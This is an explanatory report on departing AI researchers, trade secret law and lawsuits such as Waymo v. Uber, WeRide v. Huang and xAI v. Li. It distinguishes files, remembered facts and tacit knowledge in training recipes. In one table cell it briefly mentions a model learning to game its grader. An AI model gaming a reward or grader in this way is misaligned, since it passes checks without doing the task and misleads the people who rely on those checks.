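# Departing AI Staff and the Transfer of Know-How to Rival Labs

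## What a departing researcher carries, and what the law protects

AI developers keep most of their training methods secret, and the people who know those methods often change employers. A researcher who moves to another lab takes some of the first lab's know-how, meaning what the lab knows about building models and outsiders don't. Some of this transfer is theft, some is ordinary professional experience, and much falls in between. Employers have begun to sue over the cases in between. In 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying files as he left for a job at OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI as well.

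What the new employer gains from such a move depends on the form in which the researcher holds the knowledge. The old employer's options depend on trade secret law and, in practice, very often on California law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, where the rules favour departing employees more than in most other states.

### Files, remembered facts and tacit knowledge

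A large language model learns by predicting text. A program feeds it batches of text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that error, and repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The lab then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant through post-training, using methods such as reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good outputs). The training recipe is the lab's choice of data mixture, order of stages, settings and reward design.

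Suppose an engineer who helped run such a training job resigns to join a competitor. She could copy the run's configuration file, a text file the training program reads when it starts. It may hold hundreds of values, such as the number of layers in the model, the batch size, the schedule for the learning rate (how large an adjustment the program makes at each step) and the share of text to draw from each source. Hardly anyone could memorise them all, but a team that has never met the engineer could read every value from an exact copy. Copying also tends to leave a record on the company's servers or in a cloud account.

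She may also remember that the lab got its best results when about a third of the text in the last stage was computer code (the figure is invented). She could tell the hiring lab this in one sentence, and no server log would show that she remembered it. Her old lab may have needed dozens of trial runs to find the ratio, and the hiring lab can skip most of them if its own data is similar enough for the ratio to hold. But she may forget how the team filtered the code, which could matter just as much.

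She also carries a feel for the training run itself. The measure of error, which engineers call the loss, normally falls along a fairly smooth curve, but it sometimes jumps. Some of these spikes disappear within a few hundred steps and do no harm. Others mark the point where training starts to fail, and the team has to stop, return to a saved copy of the model and restart with smaller adjustments or without the data that caused the problem. Someone who has watched many runs can often tell a harmless spike from a dangerous one before she can explain how. She can give colleagues a rule, but it will have exceptions that she cannot list in advance. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully write down. Researchers have tried to measure how much it contributes to an engineer's value among laser builders and chip makers. The hiring lab can get it only by having her work on its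 own training runs.

Knowledge can move between these forms. If she writes down "ignore any spike that recovers within 200 steps", part of her judgement becomes a fact that anyone can repeat. If the lab then builds the rule into its monitoring software, the rule is also stored in a file. Most parts of a training recipe exist in all three forms at once.

| Part of the recipe | In files | In memory | Tacit |
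|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Exact share of each source; filtering code | Rough ratios; which sources helped | Judging whether a new dataset is any good |
| Order of stages | Exact points at which one stage gives way to the next | The sequence itself | Seeing when a model is ready for the next stage |
| Settings | Hundreds of values | The handful that mattered most | Knowing what to change when the model gets larger |
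| Reward design | Grading programs and test tasks | Which behaviour the lab rewarded, and roughly how | Noticing that a model has learned to game the grader |

The order of stages is short enough for a departing researcher to remember nearly all of it. There are too many settings to remember, so without the file she would have to work out most of them again by experiment, though she would know where to start.

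Negative know-how, the knowledge of what a lab tried without success, can also take any of these forms. A spreadsheet of abandoned runs is a file. Someone may remember that a promising change to the architecture stopped helping above a certain model size, and an experienced researcher's reluctance to pursue a certain kind of idea may be tacit. Such knowledge is easy to underrate because it never appears in the finished product. The trade-secret expert James Pooley estimated in Courthouse News' *Worker Mobility & Trade Secrets Still at Odds After Waymo-Uber War* that more than 90 percent of research and development money goes toward learning what does not work. Pooley favours strong protection, but a large share is plausible for a field that relies on trial and error. According to the same article, Waymo, the self-driving company that Google spun off, valued one set of such lessons at $50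 million in a suit that accused Uber of obtaining them through an engineer it had hired.

### Trade secrets and general skill

Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) has allowed a company to sue in federal court if it believes someone has taken its trade secrets. The definition of a trade secret in the *United States Code* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2021) covers all types of business, scientific and technical information, "whether tangible or intangible", that meet two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

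A configuration file on a restricted server will usually meet both conditions. A data ratio that exists only in someone's head may also meet them, since the definition does not require information to be written down. The ratio is not a secret if the lab has published it or if its competitors all know it already, even if the wider public has never heard of it. The 2016 amendment settled that point by changing the test from what "the public" knows to what people who could profit from the information know.

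A company can lose protection for information if it fails to take reasonable measures to keep it secret. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company*, a California appeal between two lock makers, Justice Fybel (2002) accepted the confidentiality agreements that Schlage's executives had signed as a reasonable precaution. But for the purposes of the appeal, he refused to protect papers that Schlage had shown to a retailer, because the company could not produce a secrecy agreement with that retailer.

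A plaintiff must show both that it has a trade secret and that the secret was misappropriated. Under the DTSA, misappropriation can happen by acquisition, disclosure or use. Acquiring a secret is misappropriation if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, such as theft, bribery, or breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent is misappropriation if, among other cases, the person obtained it improperly or had reason to know that it came from someone who owed the owner a duty to keep it secret. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.

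These rules treat the engineer's configuration file and the ratio she remembers differently. If she uploads the file to a private account in breach of her confidentiality agreement, the upload may itself count as wrongful acquisition, and her old lab can sue before any competitor has seen the file. She learned the ratio properly, on the job, so remembering it is not misappropriation, but telling her new colleagues is. The hiring lab also misappropriates the ratio if it uses it in a training run while having reason to know where it came from. The issue in xAI's suit against OpenAI was whether a hiring lab had done anything of this kind. California courts require plaintiffs to show even more. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* recounts that a state appeals court held in Silvaco v. Intel (2010) that merely possessing a trade secret, without using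 it, is not misappropriation.

However, an older rule lets people who change jobs take their general skill, knowledge and experience with them, including what they learned at their last employer's expense. In a leading federal appeals case (Browning, 1965), a division of Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing had developed an improved precision tape recorder, and Winston Research later produced a similar machine with help from the division's former employees. The appeals court reversed the part of an order that stopped Winston from using the employees' knowledge of what not to do.

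It is hard to say in general terms where skill ends and secrets begin, and courts have used the word "know-how" for both. In *Tempo Instrument, Inc. v. Logitek, Inc* (E.D.N.Y. 1964), the federal court found some evidence that the plaintiff had kept a circuit secret, but it treated the know-how around the circuit, the techniques of purchasing, manufacturing and testing, as general knowledge and experience. In the Schlage case, by contrast, Fybel called technical know-how the quintessential trade secret. He was referring to casting methods and the chemistry of plating baths, which a company can specify. The rulings seem to differ because the knowledge in Schlage was more definite, though the evidence of secrecy in Tempo was also thin.

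California law requires a plaintiff to describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from the general knowledge of the trade and from the special knowledge of people skilled in it. In Schlage's case, the pricing and process categories met this test, but "information about Schlage's new products" was too broad. A data ratio would meet it easily. A researcher's feel for loss spikes probably would not, because describing it that precisely would turn it from tacit into explicit knowledge.

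Lawyers have disagreed about negative know-how, the knowledge of what does not work, more than about any other category. A 1939 definition required a business to use its secret continuously, which excluded failed experiments. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model statute that California adopted in 1984, dropped that requirement, and the law firm Banner Witcoff notes that the Act covers the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. The Winston ruling, however, suggests that negative know-how is not protected.

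Judge William Alsup, who presided over Waymo v. Uber, asked the lawyers whether engineers had to get lobotomies before starting their next job. According to Maxwell Pritt, who represented Uber, Alsup tentatively concluded that costly negative results can be trade secrets unless they have become practical insight that forms part of an engineer's general skill. Pritt gives the example of a researcher who spent years at one company establishing that a certain approach to lasers is a dead end. When his team at the next company proposes the same approach, he shakes his head, and Pritt asks whether that discloses a secret. Pritt would protect negative information only where it reveals something that does work, such as a list of businesses that did not become customers, from which a rival could work out who did.

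Pooley's reply to such arguments is that companies will not pay for research if a competitor can collect the lessons by hiring someone. Waymo v. Uber did not resolve the dispute, because the companies settled during the trial. The dispute may matter less in practice than in principle. Courthouse News reported that companies do not sue over negative information alone, since they could hardly detect its use unless files were missing. A lab has a case if its spreadsheet of failed runs turns up in a former employee's cloud account, but it will probably never find out if she only advises her new colleagues against an approach she saw fail.

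### Whether a court can keep someone out of a job

Because a lab would rather prevent a leak than collect damages for it, much of the legal dispute takes place in the first weeks of a lawsuit. The complaint opens the suit and sets out the facts the plaintiff alleges and the legal claims based on them. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant asks the judge to end the case because those facts, even if true, would not amount to a legal wrong. A temporary restraining order is an emergency order that briefly preserves the status quo until the judge can hold a proper hearing. A preliminary injunction is an order that normally lasts until trial, and a judge grants it after weighing how likely the plaintiff is to win and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

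The most drastic order an employer can ask for bars a former employee from the new job altogether. The leading example is PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995), an appeals court decision available from WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's soft-drink business in California, which had annual revenues above $500 million. He knew the company's three-year strategic plan, its pricing for the coming year and its "attack plans" for particular markets. In November 1994 he accepted a senior post at Quaker Oats, which owned the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple, while telling his superiors that he was still deciding. PepsiCo sued within days of his resignation. The trial judge granted a temporary restraining order the same day but cancelled it two days later, finding that it rested on speculation. After a full hearing, he issued an injunction that kept Redmond out of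 the Quaker job until the end of May 1995.

PepsiCo argued that Redmond could not help relying on what he knew when he made decisions about competing drinks. It did not allege that he had taken documents. The appeals court agreed that a plaintiff can win on that basis, which lawyers call inevitable disclosure, and remarked that Redmond would have needed "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information" to avoid using what he knew. Summaries of the doctrine tend to leave out the opinion's limits. The judges distinguished Redmond's particular knowledge of PepsiCo's plans from his general skills, and they relied on the trial judge's finding that he had lied and could not be trusted. They also approved of an earlier decision dismissing a complaint by the company Teradyne, because it alleged only that former employees could misuse secrets and that Teradyne feared they would.

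California, by contrast, voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The rule is in Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code and dates back to 1872. It covers non-competes, which bar a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set period. Sections 16601 to 16607 contain the exceptions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1076* analysis. The best known exception concerns people who sell a business.

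In 2023 the legislature tightened the language. The version in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) voids any non-compete in employment "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless it fits one of those exceptions. It applies even if the restrained person did not sign the contract, so two companies cannot evade it by agreeing between themselves. A companion provision, which the California Workplace Law Blog's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* describes, makes it unlawful to impose such a clause. Older decisions had suggested that a non-compete might survive if an employer needed it to protect trade secrets, and Pritt still treated that exception as good law in 2018. The exception is hard to reconcile with the wording in force since January 2024, although the legislature declared that it was only restating existing law.

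Whyte v. Schlage Lock tested whether an employer without a non-compete could get much the same result through inevitable disclosure. Douglas Whyte handled Schlage's sales to Home Depot, which accounted for 38 percent of the company's sales. On June 3, 2000, he accepted a nearly identical job at Schlage's rival Kwikset, and two days later he sat in on confidential meetings with Home Depot on Schlage's behalf. After a judge issued a temporary restraining order requiring him to return confidential material, he handed over a bag of shredded documents and sixteen destroyed disks. He denied having taken any secrets, and Kwikset managers testified that he had disclosed none.

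Fybel admitted that he could not distinguish these facts from PepsiCo's. He also acknowledged that most jurisdictions that had considered inevitable disclosure accepted it in some form, and that Schlage sought only a modest order stopping Whyte from selling door locks to Home Depot. He still rejected the doctrine. He reasoned that an employee who signs a confidentiality agreement has promised to keep secrets, and that a court that later forbids her to take a job turns that promise into a non-compete she never agreed to and the employer never paid for. An employer in California must therefore prove actual or threatened misappropriation. The trial judge found that Schlage had not done so, and the appeals court let that finding stand, though it said it had serious concerns about evidence that Whyte had taken secrets or destroyed evidence.

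The DTSA is closer to Whyte than to PepsiCo. Under govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a federal judge may forbid actual or threatened misappropriation, but the order may not prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship. Any conditions on the employment must rest on "evidence of threatened misappropriation and not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with state laws against restraints on lawful work, which brings section 16600 into federal cases from California. But the DTSA leaves state remedies in place, so a lab in Illinois, where PepsiCo's reasoning applies, could bring a state claim alongside the federal one and ask for an order that the DTSA alone would not support.

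### How far the law reaches each form

The engineer's old lab can pursue a claim over the configuration file more easily than over anything else she might carry. The lab can describe the file line by line in a complaint and can often produce a log of the copying. A judge can order her to return it without having to decide what knowledge she may use in her new job.

The remembered ratio may be just as valuable and is in principle also a trade secret, but the lab must show that she passed it on or that the hiring lab used it. In older industries, outsiders can often see that a secret is being used. Beck Reed Riden gives the example of a salesman who leaves with a customer list, after which his new employer starts calling the customers. It is harder to see from outside that a model was trained on one-third code, and a competitor could lawfully have reached the same ratio through its own experiments.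 Any proof is in the competitor's internal records, which a plaintiff normally sees only in discovery, when the parties must hand over relevant documents. A complaint that cannot yet connect the hiring lab to the secret may be dismissed before discovery.

The law can hardly protect a departing researcher's sense of which spikes in a training run are harmless. It looks like general skill, nobody can specify it in a complaint, and a judge could hardly forbid her to use it without forbidding her to work on training runs. An order based on inevitable disclosure does something close to this. The injunction against Redmond nominally protected PepsiCo's plans, but while it kept him out of the job at Quaker, it also kept Quaker from benefiting from whatever else he had learned in ten years at PepsiCo. California courts will not issue such an order, so a lab there can lawfully acquire a competitor's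 tacit knowledge by hiring the people who have it.

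## Waymo v. Uber and WeRide v. Huang: proving that a rival used what an engineer took

Lawyers for AI labs have had to borrow much of their thinking about proof from disputes between developers of self-driving cars. In two of these, the plaintiff could show that an engineer had copied files before joining a competitor, but had far less evidence that the competitor had used them. Waymo sued Uber in 2017 and settled partway through the trial. WeRide sued its former hardware director, Kun Huang, and his new employer in 2018. It won an early order partly because the new employer had progressed so fast.

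### Waymo's files and Uber's lidar

Anthony Levandowski led the team at Google that built lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses at its surroundings and measures the reflections. Google's self-driving project became Waymo in December 2016, after he left. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2019), he had decided by September 2015 to leave and start a company, and that autumn he began talking with Uber executives about Uber investing in the new company or buying it.

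The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017), by Judge Alsup, describes the following months. On December 11, 2015, Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 files from a restricted design server to his work laptop, a total of 9.7 gigabytes that included 2 gigabytes from the lidar folders. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on December 18 he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system. In January he exported six more documents, told a colleague that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar, and formed Ottomotto (usually called Otto). He resigned without notice on January 27. Uber bought Otto that August for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving work.

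Waymo became suspicious in the summer of 2016, when several employees left abruptly to join Levandowski, and around October a Google forensic engineer found the downloads. Waymo did not sue yet, because it had no evidence that Uber was using the files. Then, on December 13, employees of a component supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee an email with the subject line "OTTO FILES" and attached drawings of a circuit board that, in Waymo's view, closely resembled the one in its own lidar. In February 2017 Waymo requested public records from Nevada and received a document in which Otto had described a custom 64-laser lidar built in-house, and it sued two weeks later.

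An AI lab is less likely to have this kind of luck, because its rival trains models on computers that the rival controls and has no reason to send a training recipe to an outside manufacturer.

Alsup found compelling evidence that Levandowski had taken the files, and concluded that Uber had known or should have known. The evidence that Uber had used them was weaker. Waymo claimed 121 trade secrets, but Alsup wrote that not all of them qualified and that Waymo had traced few of them into Uber's technology. He dismissed one as "Optics 101". The best evidence of use came from an inspection of Uber's then-current lidar, Fuji, which positioned its laser diodes on the circuit board exactly as Waymo's did. Waymo said it had needed months of trial and error to settle on that position. An Uber engineer testified that the figure specifying the position had little importance and "was easy to type",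 but Alsup did not find this credible.

Waymo also alleged patent infringement, but it wrongly inferred the design of Uber's device from outside evidence. Its expert relied on the misdirected drawings and the Nevada filing to predict under oath that the device, Fuji, sent and received light through a single lens. It did not, and Alsup called the expert "flat-out wrong".

Uber's searches of its own servers had found none of the 14,000 files. Alsup gave this little weight, since Levandowski could consult the files on a personal device without ever moving them to Uber. He wrote that such misuse might be "virtually untraceable" because Uber could credit any breakthrough to independent work or to Levandowski's brilliance. He therefore ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from lidar, to do everything in its power to get the files back, and to account for everyone who had seen or heard any part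 of them. But he refused to stop Uber from using even the design features that looked copied, because he thought Waymo had shown too little misappropriation to justify that much disruption.

### What Waymo settled for

By September 2017 the list of 121 secrets had shrunk to nine, and Waymo wanted $2.6 billion for one of them alone, according to Kendall's *Hearing offers peek at what Uber stands to lose in Waymo trial* (2017). Eight remained in January 2018, when Alsup drafted the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Penultimate Jury Instructions on Trade Secret Misappropriation*. Waymo had chosen to claim the benefit Uber gained from using or disclosing the secrets, so it could not win damages by proving only that Uber had acquired them. The benefit could be faster development or lower costs, but it did not count if Uber would have achieved it anyway.

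Under the draft's broad definition of use, an engineer who studies a copy of a secret design while working on his new employer's design has used the secret, even if the two designs turn out differently. The same rule would cover an AI researcher who reads her old lab's configuration file at home while planning a new training run, and the finished model might contain no evidence of it.

Waymo had strong evidence of what Uber knew. Before buying Otto, Uber had commissioned the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg to examine Levandowski's files and devices. According to Courthouse News, Uber's lawyers acknowledged before trial that people at Uber had seen the firm's report, which showed that Levandowski had taken Waymo's files. Waymo's lawyer told Alsup that documents in the report contained two of Waymo's secrets and that Otto had used one of them. But at trial, Waymo had trouble showing that the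 files were secrets. Courthouse News reported that on the fourth day the jury's attention turned to a Waymo engineer who had told the company's lawyers in 2016 that the files were "low value".

The companies settled the next morning. Waymo received 0.34 percent of Uber's shares, worth about $245 million, according to Sage, Levine and Somerville's *Waymo accepts $245 million and Uber's 'regret' to settle self-driving car dispute* (2018). Waymo had asked for at least $1 billion the year before, and Uber's board had rejected a $500 million deal earlier that week. After four days of testimony, Waymo had presented little public evidence that Uber used its secrets, the same article notes. Uber also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software, although the suit had concerned only hardware, according to Fortune's *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's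 Waymo Unit* (2018). In *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* (2018), Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi, expressed regret but said he did not believe that any secrets had reached Uber or that Uber had used any.

The settlement amount therefore reflects what both sides feared from a verdict, so it doesn't measure what Uber learned. Uber's visible gain was small. It had planned to have self-driving cars in 20 cities by the end of 2018, but when it settled it had small pilots in two. Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski* reports that Uber sold the unit to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020. The lawsuit itself delayed Uber and led it to fire the head of its project, so the small gain doesn't prove the files were worthless.

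### The criminal case

In August 2019 a federal grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. The charges concerned what he took and what he intended, so prosecutors did not have to prove what Waymo had struggled to prove, that any of the secrets had ended up in Uber's lidar.

He pleaded guilty in March 2020 to one count. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, the count covered an internal document that tracked the project's weekly progress, but none of the circuit-board designs. He admitted downloading the document to benefit himself and Uber, and accepted that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million. In August 2020 Alsup, who called the offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen," sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him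 to pay Waymo $756,499.22.

Levandowski had not yet gone to prison when President Trump gave him a full pardon on January 20, 2021, because Alsup had postponed the start of the sentence until the pandemic's risks subsided. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) lists the investor Peter Thiel among the pardon's supporters.

### Ten weeks at AllRide

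WeRide's case began similarly. Huang ran hardware engineering at WeRide, which was developing self-driving cars for the Chinese market. In August 2018 he left for a new competitor, AllRide, which operated with a closely related Chinese company. WeRide asked for a preliminary injunction, and Judge Edward Davila granted most of it in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* in March 2019.

Davila first considered the claim against Huang, who had signed a confidentiality agreement and had begun downloading more data at about the time he started thinking of leaving. On August 7, Huang copied 1,192 files to a USB device, deleted files from one company laptop and erased another. He objected that WeRide had examined the device and found none of the ten pieces of source code that it claimed as secrets. Davila replied that direct evidence of misappropriation is rare, and found that WeRide would probably win against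 Huang.

That left the step from Huang to AllRide, which rested on four pieces of evidence.

1. Huang held a senior technical post at AllRide, so he was in a position to put WeRide's code to work.
2. On October 22, ten weeks after his last day at WeRide, AllRide showed a video of its car at a recruiting event. With nobody in the driver's seat, the car followed a detailed map, stopped for pedestrians and changed lanes to pass a slower vehicle. WeRide's expert, the robotics researcher Matthew Walter, said no company could have developed this independently in ten weeks.
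3. AllRide mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did. Most designs put it on the bumper or the rear-view mirror. Walter explained that part of WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that spot.
4. AllRide probably had reason to know what Huang had done, given his seniority and the team of engineers already working there.

Davila held that these facts together raised serious enough questions to justify an injunction. The order barred AllRide and Huang from using WeRide's confidential information or destroying evidence, and let WeRide's lawyers and experts examine AllRide's source code. He refused an injunction on the trade-secret claim against WeRide's former chief executive, Jing Wang, because WeRide did not allege that Wang had taken any secrets himself and had not tied him closely enough to AllRide.

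The radar may have been better evidence than the video. Walter testified that the radar's position had no inherent advantage, and two teams working separately have little reason to choose the same position unless it offers one. AllRide responded with a picture of a Waymo car whose radar was also in the middle of the roof, though further back.

AllRide later gave further reasons to doubt the claim about speed. It said that it already had engineers when Huang arrived and that they had built on Autoware, which is free self-driving software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2020) describes the experts' disagreement. One AllRide expert thought the car could have changed lanes with a remote control, AllRide's own code and a file of coordinates to follow, but AllRide had not kept the coordinate files. Another thought that Autoware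 could have managed all the manoeuvres with minor changes, though he had not examined AllRide's code. Walter examined the code and concluded that it could not do what AllRide's engineer had described, and WeRide argued that AllRide had handed over fake code.

AllRide had also lost most of its early email. Its server deleted messages after 90 days, and the company left that setting on until June 2019, long after WeRide had sued and three months after Davila had ordered it to preserve evidence. The lost messages included weekly reports in which engineers named the code files they had worked on. In April 2020 Davila struck the defendants' answers to the complaint and entered default against them, according to Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020). The parties settled soon afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors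 Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020), so no jury decided whether ten weeks was too short.

### Speed as evidence against an AI lab

A judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI before the two sides exchanged evidence. Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, then considered whether AI labs could argue from the speed of a rival's work, as WeRide did. She calls this inference a powerful tool, particularly when an expert can estimate how long independent work would have taken. But she doubts that it will be easy to use against an AI lab, because labs release models with new abilities all the time.

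The doubt seems justified, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a judge initially sees a 20 percent chance that a competitor used stolen files. A company with the files would have had a 50 percent chance of producing the video in ten weeks, and a company without them a 1 percent chance. After seeing the video, the judge should put the chance of use at about 93 percent. If free software raises the chance of producing the video without the files from 1 to 25 percent, the judge's estimate should be 33 percent instead. Now suppose the competitor is a large AI lab that has just hired a rival's researcher. It might have an 80 percent chance of releasing a clearly better model within a few months if it uses stolen files, and a 70 percent chance if it doesn't. The release should then raise the judge's estimate only from 20 to 22 percent.

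The inference works better against a start-up that has never trained a large model and suddenly produces a good one. But such a company may be fast because it hired experienced people, which is lawful. WeRide is an example. Wang and several others founded it in early 2017, and Wang and Huang had both worked on self-driving cars at Baidu. It completed its first test on a public road that June, faster than any other company in the field. A founder's tacit knowledge speeds up the work just as stolen code would, so a court can't tell from the date of a demonstration whether a company used stolen code.

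Labs also find the same methods independently. They read the same papers, buy similar chips and test their models on many of the same problems, so two labs may well develop the same good data mixture or reward design lawfully.

Tishler also asks how a plaintiff could show that one stolen file contributed to one ability when developers cannot say how a particular input shaped a model's behaviour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have acknowledged that developers do not fully understand how their models work. A training recipe affects a model only by changing the adjustments made over the whole training run, together with the data, the computing power and every other choice, so no part of the finished model corresponds to the file.

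This argument is weaker for use than for damages. Whether a lab used a stolen file depends on what its engineers did, and a court can establish that from configuration files, code histories and messages without understanding the model. But a plaintiff seeking compensation must usually show that the secret produced a benefit. Engineers could test this by training two small models, one with the stolen setting and one without, but a difference between small models may disappear in large ones, and repeating a full-scale run for a lawsuit would be extremely expensive.

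### Signs that a plaintiff could look for

Tishler collects several earlier cases that survived a motion to dismiss on evidence visible from outside the defendant's company. In Autodesk v. ZWCAD, the defendant's software reproduced odd bugs from Autodesk's code. In a case about garden hoses, the defendant had been unable to make a compact hose until it received the plaintiff's designs. In 3D Systems v. Wynne, the defendant's patent filings covered technology similar to the alleged secrets. For AI, she suggests searching a competitor's products, papers and patents for an architecture choice or test result that would be surprising without access to the stolen material.

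The bugs are probably the best guide because, like WeRide's radar position, they offer no advantage that would lead another team to them independently. A language model might show something similar in how it divides text into units before processing it, which outsiders can partly work out from how a service counts and charges for text. If two labs' models split rare words in the same peculiar way, general progress would be an unlikely explanation. But both labs might have started from the same public software, and most of a training recipe leaves no such trace.

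Even in discovery, a configuration file showing that a third of the last-stage data was code would not reveal whether the idea came from an experiment or from a new colleague's memory, though the records around it might. If the team found the ratio itself, it will normally have left a series of trial runs with other ratios, which may be missing if it was told the answer. Alsup reasoned similarly about the laser diodes when he noted that Uber could not credibly explain how it had arrived at Waymo's exact figure.

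Tishler therefore advises plaintiffs to demand, no later than the day they sue, that a competitor preserve its engineering records. In WeRide's case, even a demand that day might have come too late to save some of AllRide's records. AllRide said its engineers had been developing the technology before Huang officially joined on August 13, 2018, but the earliest code it turned over in the lawsuit dated from August 24.

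## xAI v. Li: an engineer accused of copying files before joining OpenAI

xAI sued Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025, less than five weeks after the day on which it says he copied its files. Waymo had needed more than a year to get from Levandowski's downloads to a lawsuit, and by then he was running Uber's self-driving work. Li never started at OpenAI. His case is mainly about what a lab can do in the first weeks, when it knows that files have left but can't show that a competitor has them.

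### What xAI alleges

Most public information about these events comes from one side, through xAI's *Complaint* (2025). Li received a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok, and xAI says he had access to and responsibility for components across its entire technology stack.

Li's pay included xAI shares. In June 2025 xAI arranged for him to sell some of them for more than $4.7 million, and he received the cash on July 23. He then persuaded the company to arrange a second sale, for $2.2 million, and received that money on July 25. xAI says it agreed to the second sale because it valued his work and wanted to keep him.

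On the same day, according to xAI, Li copied confidential files from his company laptop to storage he controlled. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on July 28, after accepting a job at OpenAI that was due to start on August 19. On August 1, his last day, he signed an exit certificate. In it he declared that he had searched for and returned all company documents, and promised to hand over and then delete any confidential information on his personal systems.

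xAI discovered the copying on August 11 and sent him a demand letter that day. Li hired a criminal defence lawyer, who accompanied him to meetings with xAI on August 14 and 15. xAI says that Li admitted there, and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken its files intentionally and tried to cover his tracks. In one passage of the complaint xAI calls this an admission that he misappropriated trade secrets. Its more detailed description mentions only taking and hiding files, and a person can admit to that without conceding that the files were trade secrets. Nor does xAI say that Li admitted giving anything to OpenAI. Neither Li nor OpenAI immediately responded when Brittain asked them for comment for Reuters.

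On August 18, the day before he was due to start at OpenAI, Li signed an agreement that let a forensic expert copy his devices and accounts. He also promised to supply his passwords and not change them. xAI then found that he had not supplied a working password for the account to which he had uploaded the files. According to xAI, he had changed it on August 11, after receiving the demand letter, and his lawyer said Li could not remember it. xAI says it also found its material in other accounts that Li had not disclosed. Ten days after the agreement, it sued him for breach of the confidentiality agreement and the exit certificate, misappropriation under the DTSA, violation of California's computer-access law, and fraud.

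### Whether the files could save a rival billions

xAI claims that with the secrets Li took, a competitor such as OpenAI could avoid spending "billions in R&D dollars" and years of its engineers' time. It supports this mainly with what it spent itself, which it puts at billions of dollars over several years. Li's broad access adds some weight, since he was in a position to copy material from every part of the system. At a hearing a few days later the alleged theft concerned xAI's "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). A complete code base could contain much of a training recipe, including the programs that filter data and those that grade a model's answers.

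But in the complaint, xAI does not name any of the files or give their number or total size. It describes them only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. Elsewhere it lists model weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts among its secrets, without saying which of these Li took. Some could be far more useful to a competitor than others. Weights are the internal numbers of a trained model, and anyone with the weights, the code to run them and enough chips could run Grok without training it. A system prompt is standing instructions to the model, and a competitor could write its own in a few days.

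xAI had some reason to be vague. A complaint is normally public, so describing a secret in detail would destroy it, and xAI could not open the main account. Still, Waymo gave away nothing useful by reporting that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 files, and WeRide could count 1,192.

The larger weakness is that xAI's spending is a poor guide to what a competitor would save. Much of the cost of a large model is computing power, which a competitor with the files would still have to pay for. OpenAI also had its own models, code and training methods. In the Waymo trial, the draft jury instructions excluded any benefit that Uber would have gained without the secrets, and applying the same reasoning here would considerably reduce xAI's figure.

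Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has spent $4 billion on computing power for its final training runs and $1 billion on research, including trial runs. An engineer then leaves with files containing half the research results. A start-up with none of these results might save up to $500 million. An established competitor that has already worked out nine-tenths of them would save about $50 million, and less if some of the methods do not suit its own systems.

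xAI's claim is also hard to test because it argues elsewhere in the complaint that the full harm "may be impossible to assess". Plaintiffs who want an injunction often say this, since they must persuade the judge that money alone would not repair the damage. It leaves the billions as an assertion about what the files could do for some competitor, with no estimate of what they would have done for OpenAI.

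### The restraining order, term by term

Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on September 2, five days after xAI sued. Bloomberg Law reported that Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that Lin would issue one, so she did not have to decide between competing accounts of what Li had done. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) sets out the terms.

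Lin first dealt with the places where the files might be. Within three business days, Li had to:

- give up his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's confidential information
- supply the passwords, and help xAI reset any that he said he had forgotten
- return anything on paper
- list in writing every device, account and location where he had ever kept such information

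The clause on forgotten passwords fixed the gap that had made the August agreement fail. Lin also added two limits that xAI had not proposed in its complaint. Li could buy new devices and open new accounts as long as he moved nothing to them from the old ones, and the order covered only devices and accounts he had created or used since joining xAI.

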